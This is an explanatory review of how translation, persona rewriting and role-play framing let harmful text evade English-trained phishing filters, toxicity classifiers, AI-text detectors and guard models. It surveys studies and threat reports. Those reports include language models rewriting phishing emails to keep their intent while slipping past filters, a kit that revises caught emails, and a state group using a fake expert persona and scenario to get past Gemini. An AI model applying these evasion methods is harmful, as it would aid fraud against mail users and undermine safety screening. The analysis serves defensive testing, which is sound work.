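# Multilingual and persona-based rewriting as attacks on text classifiers trained mainly on English

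## Text classifiers, rewriting attacks and the English bias of training data

A text classifier, also called a detector, is a program that gives a piece of text a score and a label, such as phishing or legitimate. Mail providers use classifiers to keep spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) out of inboxes. Social media companies use them to find abusive posts, and publishers and universities use them to guess whether a machine wrote a text. AI companies use them to screen the inputs and outputs of their language models. Classifiers used this way are called guard models.

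Developers train and test these classifiers mostly on English text in a few ordinary styles. A rewriting attack exploits this by rewording a harmful message so that the classifier passes it, while keeping the message's purpose the same. The attacker might translate the request, write it in the voice of a different kind of person, or have a fictional character make it.

### How a phishing filter reaches a verdict

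Building a phishing filter starts with emails that people have already sorted into phishing and legitimate. Software cuts each email into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns the tokens into numbers. In one simple and common design, each word gets a number that grows with how often it occurs in the email and shrinks with how many other emails contain it (the name for this weighting is TF-IDF). A method called logistic regression then learns how strongly each word points towards phishing. If $x_i$ is the number for word $i$, $w_i$ its learned weight and $b$ a constant, the score $s$ is

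$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The score $s$ always falls between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the known phishing emails score close to 1 and the legitimate ones close to 0. The filter then computes $s$ for each new email and flags the email if $s$ is above a set value, the threshold.

A made-up example shows how fragile this kind of scoring can be. Suppose $b$ is −2 and the words of a crude phishing email add 4.5. Then $z$ is 2.5 and the score is 0.92, above a threshold of 0.5. If a politer version of the same request adds only 1.1, the score drops to 0.29 and the email gets through. If the email is in a language that shares no words with the training data, its words add nothing, and the score is 0.12 regardless of what the sender requests.

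Newer filters replace the word weights with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, revises those numbers based on the surrounding tokens, and then computes a single score for the whole text. Because the model learns from a large body of text before it is trained on labelled emails, it can in principle treat two wordings of the same idea alike, though how far it does so has to be tested.

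The detection rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A filter that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so the two rates need to be read together, and with the rarity of phishing in mind. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) puts phishing at roughly one percent of real inbound traffic, whereas 54.8% of the 299,306 web addresses in its training set are phishing. At the real-world rate, 10,000 messages include 100 phishing messages and 9,900 harmless ones, so a false-positive rate of just 1% produces 99 false alarms, about one for every phishing message. The system's developers therefore run it at a conservative threshold. Choosing a threshold is harder when it has to serve several languages.

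Attacks are also measured by their evasion rate, which is the share of harmful texts flagged before rewriting that the classifier no longer flags afterwards. Some studies divide by all harmful texts instead, which can change the rate considerably. If detection falls from 60% to 48%, the evasion rate is 20% by the first definition and 12% by the second.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker considered here controls only the text. They can't see the classifier's weights, retrain it or change its threshold. They start with a message that the classifier flags, and they succeed if they find another message with the same purpose that it doesn't flag.

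A rewrite counts as an evasion only if it still serves the attacker's purpose. If a rewritten phishing email no longer asks for anything, letting it through is correct, and counting it as an evasion would inflate the attack's success rate. A translation that the target can't read is no use to the attacker either. The purpose depends on the classifier. A rewritten insult still has to insult its target, while somebody trying to get past an AI-text detector mainly needs to preserve the content.

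Rewrites also differ in what they change. A neutral rewrite paraphrases the message in an ordinary style. A persona rewrite puts it in the voice of a specified kind of person or a named author, and role-play framing presents it as a character's speech or as part of a story. Because a persona rewrite changes the wording as well as the voice, a neutral rewrite is used as a control to separate the effect of the new voice from the effect of rewording.

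Email attackers control links, sender addresses and attachments as well as wording, and real filters check more than the wording. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, measured how much this extra information helps classification. They had a language model write six variants of each of 3,300 emails, then asked two other language models to sort all 23,100 messages into phishing, spam and valid. Qwen-2.5-72B labelled 1,190 phishing emails as valid when given only the subject and body, and 882 when also given the sender, links and attachment names. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the count fell from 33 to 13. These results probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because a language model invented much of the extra information under rules that gave phishing variants look-alike or made-up web domains. Still, text-only results describe just one layer of a mail filter,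 and another layer may well catch a message that gets past it.

### A test at Washington State University

*Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a 2026 student poster by Liu and Stirewalt at Washington State University, is a small, direct test of rewriting. It has not been peer reviewed. Liu and Stirewalt split about 82,000 emails labelled phishing or benign into training, validation and test sets, and trained two filters. The simpler filter, TF-IDF with logistic regression, reached an accuracy of about 98.6%. The other used DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of the transformer model BERT, and reached about 99.7%.

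The attacks assumed an outsider who could edit the email but had no access to the model's weights. One family of attacks added harmless-looking words at different positions in the email. In the other, a language model running on a local machine rewrote each phishing email as a polished professional one, with the instruction to keep its malicious intent. The results table gives these detection rates, from which the number of misses follows:

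| Attack | Detection rate | Missed per 1,000 phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 3 |
| Harmless words at the end | 99.0% | 10 |
| Harmless words at the start | 95.9% | 41 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 88.0% | 120 |

The filter's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 88.0% on phishing emails rewritten in a polished style. It missed 120 of every 1,000 emails instead of 3, a fortyfold increase, but still caught the other 880.

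Liu and Stirewalt give the evasion rate for rewriting as 11.70%, which is the drop in detection from 99.70% to 88.00% of all phishing emails. As a share of the emails caught beforehand, it is still about 11.7%, because the filter originally caught nearly all phishing emails. In the poster's table, rewriting caused about three times as many misses as adding words at the start, so the poster is wrong to call the attacks that depend on position the strongest. The comparison also included a third position, the middle of the email, but the table has no figure for it.

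The poster doesn't give the number of rewritten emails behind the 88.0% figure. The margin of error would be about two points either way with 1,000 emails and about six with 100, so the drop would be too large to be sampling error in either case. The design has bigger gaps. The poster reports no false-positive rate and gives no sign that anyone ran legitimate emails through the same rewriting, so a reader can't tell whether the filter confuses polished phishing with polished business mail or whether rewriting just shifts all its scores. The poster also doesn't describe a check that the rewritten emails still worked as phishing, and any that didn't would be wrongly counted as evasions.

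Liu and Stirewalt conclude that phishing classifiers rely heavily on telltale words and don't fully capture malicious intent. Their results fit this conclusion, but a professional rewrite changes vocabulary, grammar, tone and probably length all at once, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The finding comes from a single poster, but Toth and colleagues cite earlier work that supports it. Afane and colleagues found that rephrasing by language models substantially lowered the accuracy of established detectors, including Gmail's spam filter.

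### How far these attacks still lie in the future

At the end of the poster, Liu and Stirewalt list attacks for future work: optimising a message with a language model over several turns, multilingual phishing, and rewriting based on personas and role-play. They tested none of these, but criminals already use most of them.

Translation is the clearest case. Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, told Fox News in March 2026 that the misuse of OpenAI's models he sees most from scammers is "basic translation work". They get a message from a victim, translate it, and ask for help with the reply. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) similarly describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that mostly asked for help with fairly simple tasks such as translation. In an earlier case, from June 2025, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts producing fake job offers in English, Spanish,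 Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole.

Nothing in these cases suggests that the scammers chose a language because a classifier was weak in it. Their obvious motive was to be understood by the victim. One of the networks in the October report wrote whole fake group chats, apparently in Chinese, and had them translated in one block into English for people it had reached through American phone numbers. That moved the text towards the language that filters handle best. The worry about English-trained filters applies to messages translated into other languages, such as the job offer in Kinyarwanda. A filter that is weak in Kinyarwanda will miss that message whether or not the sender had the filter in mind.

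Scammers and state-backed groups also write as invented personas. One of the Cambodian networks used ChatGPT to write life stories for fictional investment experts, and then social media messages in their voices. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another network that used invented lovers, financial experts and police officers at the same time. State-backed groups do similar things with more care. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the Iranian group APT42 gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and used it to work out which persona or scenario would get that person to respond. It also used Gemini for translation. The same report describes a case closer to role-play framing, in which the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security expert and gave Gemini a made-up scenario to match, though the group was trying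 to get past an AI model and not a mail filter.

TechRadar's *While attackers use AI to create better phishing lures, today's cybercrime tools* describes an example of optimisation over several turns. Researchers at the security company Varonis found a phishing kit on sale called TheMailer, which uses commercial language models to write fraudulent emails and to revise those that spam filters catch. Of these cases, this is the only one plainly intended to beat a classifier. TechRadar gives no figure for how often the revised emails get through.

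All this evidence comes from companies describing activity they detected, so it can't show how common these practices are among scammers overall. It also contains no error rates. Stubbs calls the change "an evolution rather than a revolution", and Google's analysts had not seen state-backed groups reach any breakthrough. The evidence does show that the attacks on the poster's list are in use, but only controlled tests can measure how much they worsen a classifier's performance.

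### How much of the labelled data is English

Phishing classifiers learn from labelled examples, but the languages of those examples are poorly documented. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of research on malicious web addresses, notes that phishing datasets typically hold content aimed at English speakers and that attempts in other languages remain scarce. It warns that models trained on such data may do badly on phishing from other languages and cultures, but it gives no percentage for the imbalance. Toth and colleagues compared the public email collections by size, year, type of label and several other properties, but not by language. For text-message phishing, Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues (2026), in *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, found the existing datasets limited in scale and diversity. Their review covered only articles published in English, so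 it would have missed datasets described only in other languages.

The phishing collections are also narrow in time, since most of the widely used ones date from before 2010, including the SpamAssassin collection of 2003 and the Enron emails of 2004. A filter trained on them learns to recognize fraud as it looked twenty years ago, including its clumsy grammar. Toth and colleagues report a test by Pajola and colleagues in which simple classifiers trained on these collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on emails written by a language model, without any change of language.

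*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) gathered 135 datasets of hate speech and other toxic language in 36 languages. English was the most common language by a sizeable margin, followed by Italian and German. Nearly all the datasets for code-switching, the mixing of languages within one message, also included English. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) covered eight languages widely used on social media and found 29 English datasets. Wang and colleagues give that survey's total as 75, which makes the English share about 39%. The share across all languages could differ, since the survey covered only those eight.

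The surveys disagree about the trend. Wang and colleagues read the 2024 survey as showing that the dominance of English is fading, but the English share held steady in their own collection. They suggest that different search methods may explain the difference. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024) reports that almost all datasets were in English before 2017 and that the number of English datasets has kept rising since 2012. These findings can be reconciled. Other languages started from almost nothing, so their share must have grown at some point after 2017 even as the number of English datasets rose, and it may have levelled off since. Counting datasets is also a crude measure, because a collection of a thousand posts counts as much as one with millions.

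AI-text detection is a younger field, but its tests have spread to other languages faster. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (2025) lists a benchmark of social media posts in 22 languages and a shared competition that covered nine, alongside separate efforts for Russian, Spanish and Dutch. These tests don't show how much of the training data for working detectors was in English, since researchers can test a detector in languages it wasn't trained on.

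*TSM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on Wikipedia editing, reports that English makes up 44.27% of a recent edition of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages used to train many language models. These pages are unlabelled, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a base model was trained on before it was trained to detect phishing or abuse. The labelled examples for that later training are often only in English. Here, an "English-trained classifier" means one whose labelled examples are all or mostly English, even if its base model was trained on a hundred languages.

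## Why classifiers trained on English make more errors in other languages

A good translation of a phishing message changes nearly every word but keeps the message's purpose. Whether a filter trained on English still catches it depends partly on how the filter converts text into numbers. It also depends on factors outside the software, such as how polite bank emails usually are in the new language and what the people who labelled the data counted as harmful.

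### One sentence through three designs

"Verify your account within 24 hours or we will suspend it" is a typical phishing line. In Spanish it could read "Verifique su cuenta en 24 horas o la suspenderemos".

A word-count filter trained on English, like the TF-IDF filter described earlier, has no weights for Spanish words. It ignores everything in the Spanish sentence except the number 24, which also appears in the English one, so the score comes almost entirely from the constant $b$. The filter therefore passes nearly all Spanish messages if $b$ is low and flags nearly all of them, including genuine messages from the bank, if $b$ is high. Training mostly on phishing emails can produce a high $b$.

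Staples (2023), in *A Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Phishing Detection*, compared older filters with transformers on English, French and Russian emails. The transformers were only slightly more accurate when training and test emails were in the same language, but much more accurate when the test language was missing from the training data. This gap would be expected if the older filters rely on words learned in training that don't appear in the new language.

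A transformer pretrained on English usually splits unfamiliar words into pieces instead of dropping them. Its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, has a fixed list of words and word pieces drawn mostly from English. "Account" is common enough to be one token, but the Spanish "cuenta" (account) might become "cu" and "enta", and "suspenderemos" (we will suspend) might become "suspend", "ere" and "mos" (the exact cuts vary between tokenizers). The network learned the numbers that represent "cu" from English words containing those letters, so the numbers have nothing to do with bank accounts. It also learned from English sentences how to combine tokens. The piece "suspend" may still help because the English word has the same spelling. Russian and Japanese sentences lack this overlap, and an English tokenizer may break them into single characters or replace whole words with a generic symbol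 for unknown text.

Splitting words also makes messages longer in tokens, and developers usually cut texts off at a fixed number of tokens to save computing time. *PhishLLM*, a study of Japanese phishing by Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui, set the limit at 100. If an email takes 80 tokens in English and 160 in another language, that limit removes the last 60 tokens of the longer version, which may include the link or the demand for money.

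The last of the three designs starts from a multilingual encoder, a model pretrained on text in many languages. Its developers draw the list of word pieces from all those languages, so "cuenta" may well have a token of its own. The encoder turns the whole sentence into a list of numbers, the vector $h$, and fine-tuning on English phishing emails sets the weights $w$ that turn this vector into a score:

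$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

A positive $z$ means a score above 0.5. For the English sentence and its Spanish translation, the difference is

$$z_{\text{es}} - z_{\text{en}} = w \cdot (h_{\text{es}} - h_{\text{en}})$$

If the encoder gives a sentence and its translation nearly the same vector, the difference in $z$ is close to zero and the English training carries over. Researchers call this property alignment, and it is never perfect. Suppose translation into Spanish lowers $z$ by 1.5. A blunt phishing email with a $z$ of 2 falls to 0.5, and the filter still flags it. A milder one with a $z$ of 1 falls to −0.5 and gets through. The filter therefore misses borderline messages first, and those are the ones a careful attacker would write.

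The formula also implies that only the part of the shift in the direction of $w$ changes the score. An encoder can match translations well enough for a multilingual search engine and still shift them in the direction that separates phishing from ordinary mail. A developer's statement that an encoder supports a hundred languages is therefore little evidence of how well a particular filter works in any of them.

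### Partial transfer and the curse of multilinguality

Alignment is a little surprising, because many multilingual encoders learn by filling in hidden words in ordinary text in each language, without pairs of translated sentences. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual explanation for alignment in multilingual BERT (mBERT), an early and still widely used encoder. Languages share word pieces and have similar sentence structures, and training on all of them with one set of weights pulls their vectors together.

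In the example sentence, "24" and "suspend" are shared pieces, and a real email would add brand names and web addresses. Words that appear around these pieces in similar patterns, such as "account" and "cuenta", end up with similar vectors. English and Spanish share thousands of these pieces and have similar word order. English and Japanese share far fewer, which is a good reason to expect weaker transfer, but the evidence on how well the similarity of two languages predicts transfer is mixed.

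A multilingual encoder of a given size has a fixed number of weights, so the more languages it covers, the less of that capacity each one gets. Conneau and colleagues, who introduced the encoder XLM-RoBERTa in 2020, called this the curse of multilinguality. Doubling the number of languages without enlarging the model can leave an encoder that supports all of them but represents many poorly. Languages with little text on the web fare even worse, because the encoder had few examples to learn from.

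Ren and colleagues present their results as the first measurement of this curse in offensive-language detection. They compared an English classifier built on mBERT with versions also trained on French and Arabic, and found that macro-F1 (explained below) fell by 3.2 to 4.1 points on the original English test. The drop is real but probably has a different cause, because the encoder's size and pretraining languages stayed the same throughout. The added data also included a second English collection that defined "offensive" differently, and conflicting labels could lower the score even if the model had enough capacity.

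The Japanese study also shows little sign of the curse of multilinguality. When half of the training emails were in Japanese, mBERT reached 95.0% accuracy on Japanese test emails, and two encoders built for Japanese each reached 94.9%. The abstract ranks the Japanese encoders first, which the results don't support.

### Norms, labels and class proportions

Perfect alignment wouldn't remove every error. A filter learns which features go with phishing in its training emails, and some of those associations hold only in English. Meléndez and colleagues point out that Japanese phishing often uses keigo, the honorific register, to sound both polite and urgent. If most courteous, formal emails in the English data were genuine, an encoder that preserves the courtesy of the Japanese message will make it look safer to the filter.

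What counts as offensive depends on local norms. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment by Nozza with English, Italian and Spanish, in which classifiers applied to a new language mistook its taboo words for hate speech. The nearest English counterpart of a swear word used between friends may be a serious insult, which leads to a false positive. Classifiers may also miss a slur that has no English equivalent, because the English training examples contain nothing close to it.

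Labels also vary between collections in the same language. Swamy and colleagues trained classifiers on four English collections of offensive posts and found that scores fell by 2 to 30 percentage points when a classifier was tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on. Some collections are built by searching for swear words and others by searching for the names of ethnic or religious groups, and their annotators use different standards for what counts as offensive. So if a classifier scores 80 on an English collection and 60 on a separate Spanish one, the gap may come entirely from differences between the collections other than language.

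The proportion of harmful texts also differs between test sets, which changes some scores even when the classifier behaves the same way. Ren and colleagues give this factor a far bigger role than most researchers do.

### Does class balance explain the gap?

Ren and colleagues conclude that cross-lingual performance depends mainly on class balance in the target language's data, and less on the distance between the languages. Their study design can't establish this, and their first experiment is evidence against it.

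They trained an mBERT classifier on OLID, an English collection of 13,203 posts, and tested it on MLMA, which contains posts in English, French and Arabic. They measured macro-F1. To compute it, one takes each class in turn and combines precision (how many of the texts given that label deserve it) with recall (how many of the texts that deserve the label get it) into an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

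Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The classifier scored 0.795 on OLID's own test set. The table gives its scores on MLMA and the range after three kinds of joint training that added MLMA posts in all three languages. For comparison, it also gives the score of a rule that flags every post, calculated from the class proportions.

| MLMA test posts | Harmless share | English-trained (OLID) | Flag everything | After joint training |
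|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.8% | 0.431 | 0.469 | 0.512–0.538 |
| French | 20.4% | 0.366 | 0.443 | 0.563–0.637 |
| Arabic | 27.3% | 0.254 | 0.421 | 0.650–0.680 |

The English-trained classifier did worst on Arabic, which has the most balanced data. If balance determined transfer, the classifier should have done best on Arabic. The claim fits only the last column, where the classifiers had already trained on examples from each language. Balance may well help a classifier learn from new data, but that is separate from how well its English training transfers.

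Even the last column is hard to interpret, because macro-F1 tends to be higher when the classes are closer in size. A classifier that caught 70% of offensive posts and correctly passed 70% of harmless ones in every language would score about 0.58 on the English posts and 0.67 on the Arabic ones, only because the harmless class is larger in Arabic. This effect could explain part of the advantage after joint training. It also means that the original classifier is probably weaker on Arabic than its score indicates.

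Three languages are also too few, because their ranking can match almost any variable by chance, and here class balance varies together with script, language family, annotators and the size of the collection. The four experiments that Ren and colleagues say converge on their conclusion all use the same encoder and the same three sets of posts. A better test would resample one language's posts to several class proportions and keep everything else the same.

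Ren and colleagues' comparison of two English collections is more useful. Moving from OLID to English MLMA lowered the classifier's score by 0.364, and the score fell by a further 0.065 for French or 0.177 for Arabic. They call the drop within English the dataset effect and the further drops the language effect. Separating the effects this way assumes that changing collections lowers the score equally in each language, which nobody has checked. Still, the drop within English left the classifier scoring below a rule that flags everything. Testing only the Arabic posts would have made the whole drop look like an effect of language, though most of it had already appeared in English.

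### Evidence from AI-text detectors

In *DETECTRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons. They collected human texts in eight languages, all published before 2022, and had four commercial language models write counterparts, 3.46 million samples in total. To measure transfer, they trained each detector on one language at a time and tested it on the others. The headline results are averages over all eight training languages, so only an eighth of each average comes from detectors trained on English.

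Two of the detectors are fine-tuned multilingual encoders, mDeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. Others are statistical detectors, which use a language model to compute how predictable a text is, or a similar measure, and learn only a threshold from labelled examples. The scores below are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. "Three classes" means the detector must also recognise human text that a language model has polished, expanded or condensed.

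| Detector | Classes | Trained on all eight languages | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 2 | 99.96 | 97.63 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 2 | 99.95 | 96.62 |
| GECScore (statistical) | 2 | 83.22 | 78.40 |
| Binoculars (statistical) | 2 | 75.87 | 73.65 |
| mDeBERTa | 3 | 96.81 | 76.26 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 3 | 94.40 | 69.12 |

On the two-class task, mDeBERTa lost only 2.42 points according to the text of Wu and colleagues' paper, close to the difference in the table. It stayed above 95 even on Arabic, Russian and Chinese, the languages they rate as most complex. XLM-RoBERTa lost about 3 points in the table, but it lost 11, falling from 99.50 to 88.35, when the threshold was set on the training data for a false-positive rate of 1%. With its threshold set the same way, mDeBERTa lost only about 4.

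With polished human text as a third class, mDeBERTa lost 20.55 points across languages and XLM-RoBERTa lost about 25. Polished human text closely resembles machine-written text, and the two had practically the same average on the predictability measure that Wu and colleagues use to analyse errors. An encoder can evidently keep a coarse distinction across languages but lose a fine one. The same may hold for moderation systems that must separate an insult from a threat, though this study tested only AI-text detection.

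Wu and colleagues report that statistical detectors lose about 17% on Arabic, Russian and Chinese, but this figure needs some caution because their text and results table disagree about losses across languages. The text gives losses of 8.41 points for Binoculars and 15.78 for GECScore, while the table implies 2.2 and 4.8. The detailed results also show that detectors trained on English are not always most accurate on English, and that the ranking of languages varies by detector. With a threshold learned from English, Binoculars scored 66.9 on English, 60.5 on Chinese, 74.1 on Russian, 80.4 on Arabic and 82.5 on German. DetectLLM-LRR, a simpler statistical detector, did best on Arabic and worst on German.

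These detectors make more errors in other languages because they use a fixed threshold, while the scores they compare with it shift with the language. Wu and colleagues report the average log-likelihood per token, which is higher for more predictable text. English human texts averaged −2.48 and English machine texts −2.11, with the best threshold at −2.32. In Chinese the averages were closer together, at −2.47 and −2.26, and the scores were more spread out. If the scores follow a bell curve, a detector using the English threshold would catch about 71% of machine texts in English and 55% in Chinese, and would wrongly flag about 34% of human texts in English and 39% in Chinese. With a different measure of predictability, the scores can shift the other way, and the detector then performs better in the new language.

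Macko and Kopal (2025), in *CEAID*, compared detectors more evenly in Czech, German, Croatian, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. They fine-tuned every detector on the same number of texts, with equal shares of news and social media and of human and machine writing. They measured AUC, the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detectors fine-tuned on languages of the region scored 0.96 to 0.98. Statistical detectors scored 0.69 to 0.79, and ready-made detectors used without further training scored 0.56 to 0.67.

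The weakest ready-made detector, from the developers of MAGE, an English collection, had an AUC of 0.46 on Slovak. The study doesn't establish that English training caused this, because Macko and Kopal didn't test the detectors on English. Unfamiliar kinds of text may have hurt this detector as much as unfamiliar languages, since it also did worse than guessing on social media posts as a whole but somewhat better on news. None of the fine-tuned detectors was trained on English, so the study is better evidence about transfer in general than about transfer from English.

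How closely two languages are related can be an unreliable guide to how well a detector trained on one will work on the other. A detector trained only on Croatian scored 0.859 on Slovenian, a close relative spoken in a neighboring country, while one trained only on German scored 0.934 on Slovenian. A detector trained on Polish scored 0.970 on Hungarian, which is unrelated to Polish. All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, so the results don't show what happens when the script changes.

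*GenAI Content Detection Task 1* describes a competition covering fifteen languages, six of which the organisers class as unseen. It concludes that scores decline significantly on unseen languages. The winning system gives some support for this, averaging 78.2% accuracy on the nine seen languages and 73.6% on the six unseen ones. But the organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, did better on the unseen languages, averaging 81.4% against 74.3% on the seen ones. The organisers count Dutch and Spanish as seen because they appeared in a set for trial runs, but neither was in the training data. Moving both to the unseen group widens the baseline's gap, with averages of 69.4% on the languages it trained on and 83.9% on the rest.

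Macko and Kopal attribute the lower scores on training languages to differences between the competition's languages in text sources and in the models that wrote the machine texts. That is more likely than training on a language making a detector worse at it. The baseline got 94.1% on question-and-answer texts and only 61.6% on news, so a language whose test set is mostly news will look hard. Italian was in the training data, and more than half of the systems scored exactly 52.9% on it, which suggests that they gave nearly every Italian text the same label. Testers can't use averages like these to measure how much worse a detector does because the language changed.

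### Evidence from phishing filters

For phishing, the two studies of transfer disagree sharply. In a thesis, Staples trained models on one or two of three languages (English, French and Russian) and tested them on another. XLM-RoBERTa did best on average, with an accuracy of 99% on English emails, 99% on French and 95% on Russian. The abstract doesn't give the training language for each figure, so the 95% may not come from training on English alone. Still, transfer worked very well in these experiments, even across two alphabets.

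Meléndez and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on 20 genuine Japanese phishing emails, then used those models and their original versions to build a collection of 9,159 Japanese emails. They trained six classifiers on phishing data with different shares of Japanese, from none to half. Without any Japanese examples, accuracy on Japanese emails ranged from 42% to 55%. About 61% of the collection is phishing, so flagging every email would have been more accurate. With 10% Japanese in the training data, accuracy rose to between 76% and 89%.

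Missing alignment could explain such a failure, but so could several other differences between the training and test emails. The English training emails came from an existing collection, whereas language models wrote all the Japanese test emails, often with odd grammar and stray English words. Some of the phishing emails ended with a notice that they were examples. The test therefore changed both the language and the collection, and Ren and colleagues' results show how much worse a classifier can perform on a new collection even within English.

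The jump at 10% is even harder to interpret. The collection has 5,570 phishing emails and 3,589 legitimate ones, which exactly match the numbers of emails from the fine-tuned models and the original models. It therefore seems that the fine-tuned pair wrote all the phishing emails and the original pair wrote all the legitimate ones. A classifier trained with a few Japanese examples could then score well by recognising which pair had written an email, without learning anything about fraud. The improvement suggests that a little data in the target language can help a lot, but its size may not carry over to real Japanese phishing.

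Two of the six classifiers used encoders pretrained for Japanese. Without Japanese phishing examples, they scored 42% and 48%, no better than the multilingual ones. Transfer requires an encoder to handle both the target language and the language of the labelled examples well, so handling only the target language well helps little.

### What a tester can predict from the design

A tester who knows a classifier's design and training languages can make some predictions before running any tests. Each prediction comes with a sign to look for in the scores, so the test can prove it wrong.

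| Classifier | Expected result in a language missing from its labelled data | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, English training | Almost no ability to tell harmful from harmless | Nearly identical scores for all messages without English words, numbers or familiar links |
| English-only transformer | Close to guessing in other scripts, somewhat better where words resemble English ones | Far more tokens per message than in English, and better results on messages with many borrowed words |
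| Multilingual encoder, English training | Blatant cases mostly caught, borderline ones lost | Misses concentrated among messages whose English originals scored just above the threshold |
| Statistical AI-text detector | A shift in either direction | Human and machine texts both moving along the scale, with more overlap or less |

The multilingual encoder's performance is the hardest to predict, and it depends more on which languages were in the pretraining data than on how many the encoder is said to support. Performance should drop only a little on a simple two-way decision if the language has plenty of pretraining text and shares many word pieces with English. The drop should be larger with finer categories, and larger still when the operator allows very few false positives. If the encoder's pretraining included almost no text in the language, its results should be closer to those of an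 English-only transformer. Its confidence scores may stay high even then, so they are not evidence that the classifier is working.

How closely two languages are related predicts a classifier's performance less reliably than people usually assume. A detector trained on Croatian, for example, can do poorly on Slovenian, even though the languages are closely related. Results are likely to be least predictable when the test texts also come from a new source, so testers should include English texts from that source. If the classifier fails on those too, as it did on the second English collection in Ren and colleagues' study, better coverage of other languages won't fix the problem.

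## Why a change of voice or role can change the verdict

Translation changes almost every word of a message, but a rewrite within English can change the classifier's score while keeping the facts, the request and many of the words. People often call this giving the message a persona, which can mean a style of writing, an identity the sender claims or a role in a story. Each can mislead a classifier for a different reason.

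### Style, identity and fiction

Style is the way someone writes, including spelling, formality and sentence length. "Please let me know by Friday whether you can come" and "lmk by fri if ur coming" make the same request in different styles. If most of the abusive posts in a training set use slang and most of the harmless ones don't, a classifier may learn to treat slang as a sign of abuse. Similarly, a phishing filter trained on carelessly written scams and carefully written office email may learn to treat careful writing as a sign that a message is safe.

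Adding "I'm the school nurse" to "Could you send me the allergy list for Friday's trip?" doesn't change what the sender is requesting, but it can change the verdict. A classifier that reads only the text can't check the claim, and the effect of the added words depends on where similar words appeared in training. "Nurse" may lower a phishing score because it occurred mostly in genuine emails, while a bank's name may raise it because many phishing emails pretend to come from banks.

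Who sends a message can also change what it does. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of a message asking a child not to tell a parent about some chats. It is a warning sign if an unknown adult sends it, but not if an older sibling is planning a surprise present. The words are identical, so a classifier that sees only this message must give both cases the same score, however good its training data.

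Role-play framing attributes the words to a character. The sentence "'I'll have your head for this,' the queen told the cook" contains a threat, but not to a real person. The cues here are quotation marks, character names and past-tense narration. If these appeared mostly in harmless text in a toxicity classifier's training data, the classifier may pass a real insult written as dialogue. A guard model trained on many attacks disguised as stories may instead flag an innocent story.

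One message can combine all of these, as when the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security expert and made up a scenario to match. "Role-play" can also mean that attackers assign a role to the model that writes the email, or claim one for themselves when asking for it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on phishing written by language models. The role may get the model to comply, but the victim's mail filter receives only the finished email, which may show no trace of it. Studies of how often chatbots comply with such requests are therefore weak evidence of how often a filter would miss the result.

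### How style becomes a shortcut

Researchers call a feature a "shortcut" if it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is about. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) gives an example from reviews. Formal reviews often have lower ratings than those by casual viewers, so a classifier meant to recognise favourable opinions could do quite well by recognising informal writing.

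The same thing can happen in a phishing filter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 80% of the phishing emails in a training set are clumsily written, but only 10% of the legitimate ones are. A classifier that treats its clues as independent adds the logarithm of the ratio between these shares to $z$, the sum that it turns into a score. The amounts for clumsy and polished writing are

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 2.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx -1.5$$

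Polishing a clumsy email therefore lowers $z$ by about 3.6, whatever the email asks for. The table applies this to two emails.

| Email | $z$ from everything except style | Score if clumsy | Score if polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Legitimate | −1.5 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter misses the phishing email once someone polishes it, and flags the legitimate email if its sender writes clumsily. Both errors come from the same learned weight, so a classifier that is easy to evade with one style may also be unfair to people who naturally write in another.

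Testing the filter on emails from the same collection as the training emails won't reveal the problem, because clumsiness predicts phishing there too, and relying on it makes the filter more accurate. The shortcut fails only when somebody changes an email's style without changing its purpose. With a language model, an attacker can do this to a thousand emails in minutes, but can't remove the request without defeating the point of sending them.

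### The same phishing messages rewritten in three ways

Chen and colleagues tested how much the rewriting method matters. They ran ten existing phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, without retraining any of them. In one comparison, they applied three rewriting procedures from earlier studies to the same 1,600 phishing messages. One procedure mainly swaps words for synonyms, and another follows set rewriting rules. The third lets a language model rewrite fairly freely, as long as names and similar details stay consistent. Afane and colleagues developed this third procedure, and their rephrased emails had lowered the accuracy of Gmail's spam filter.

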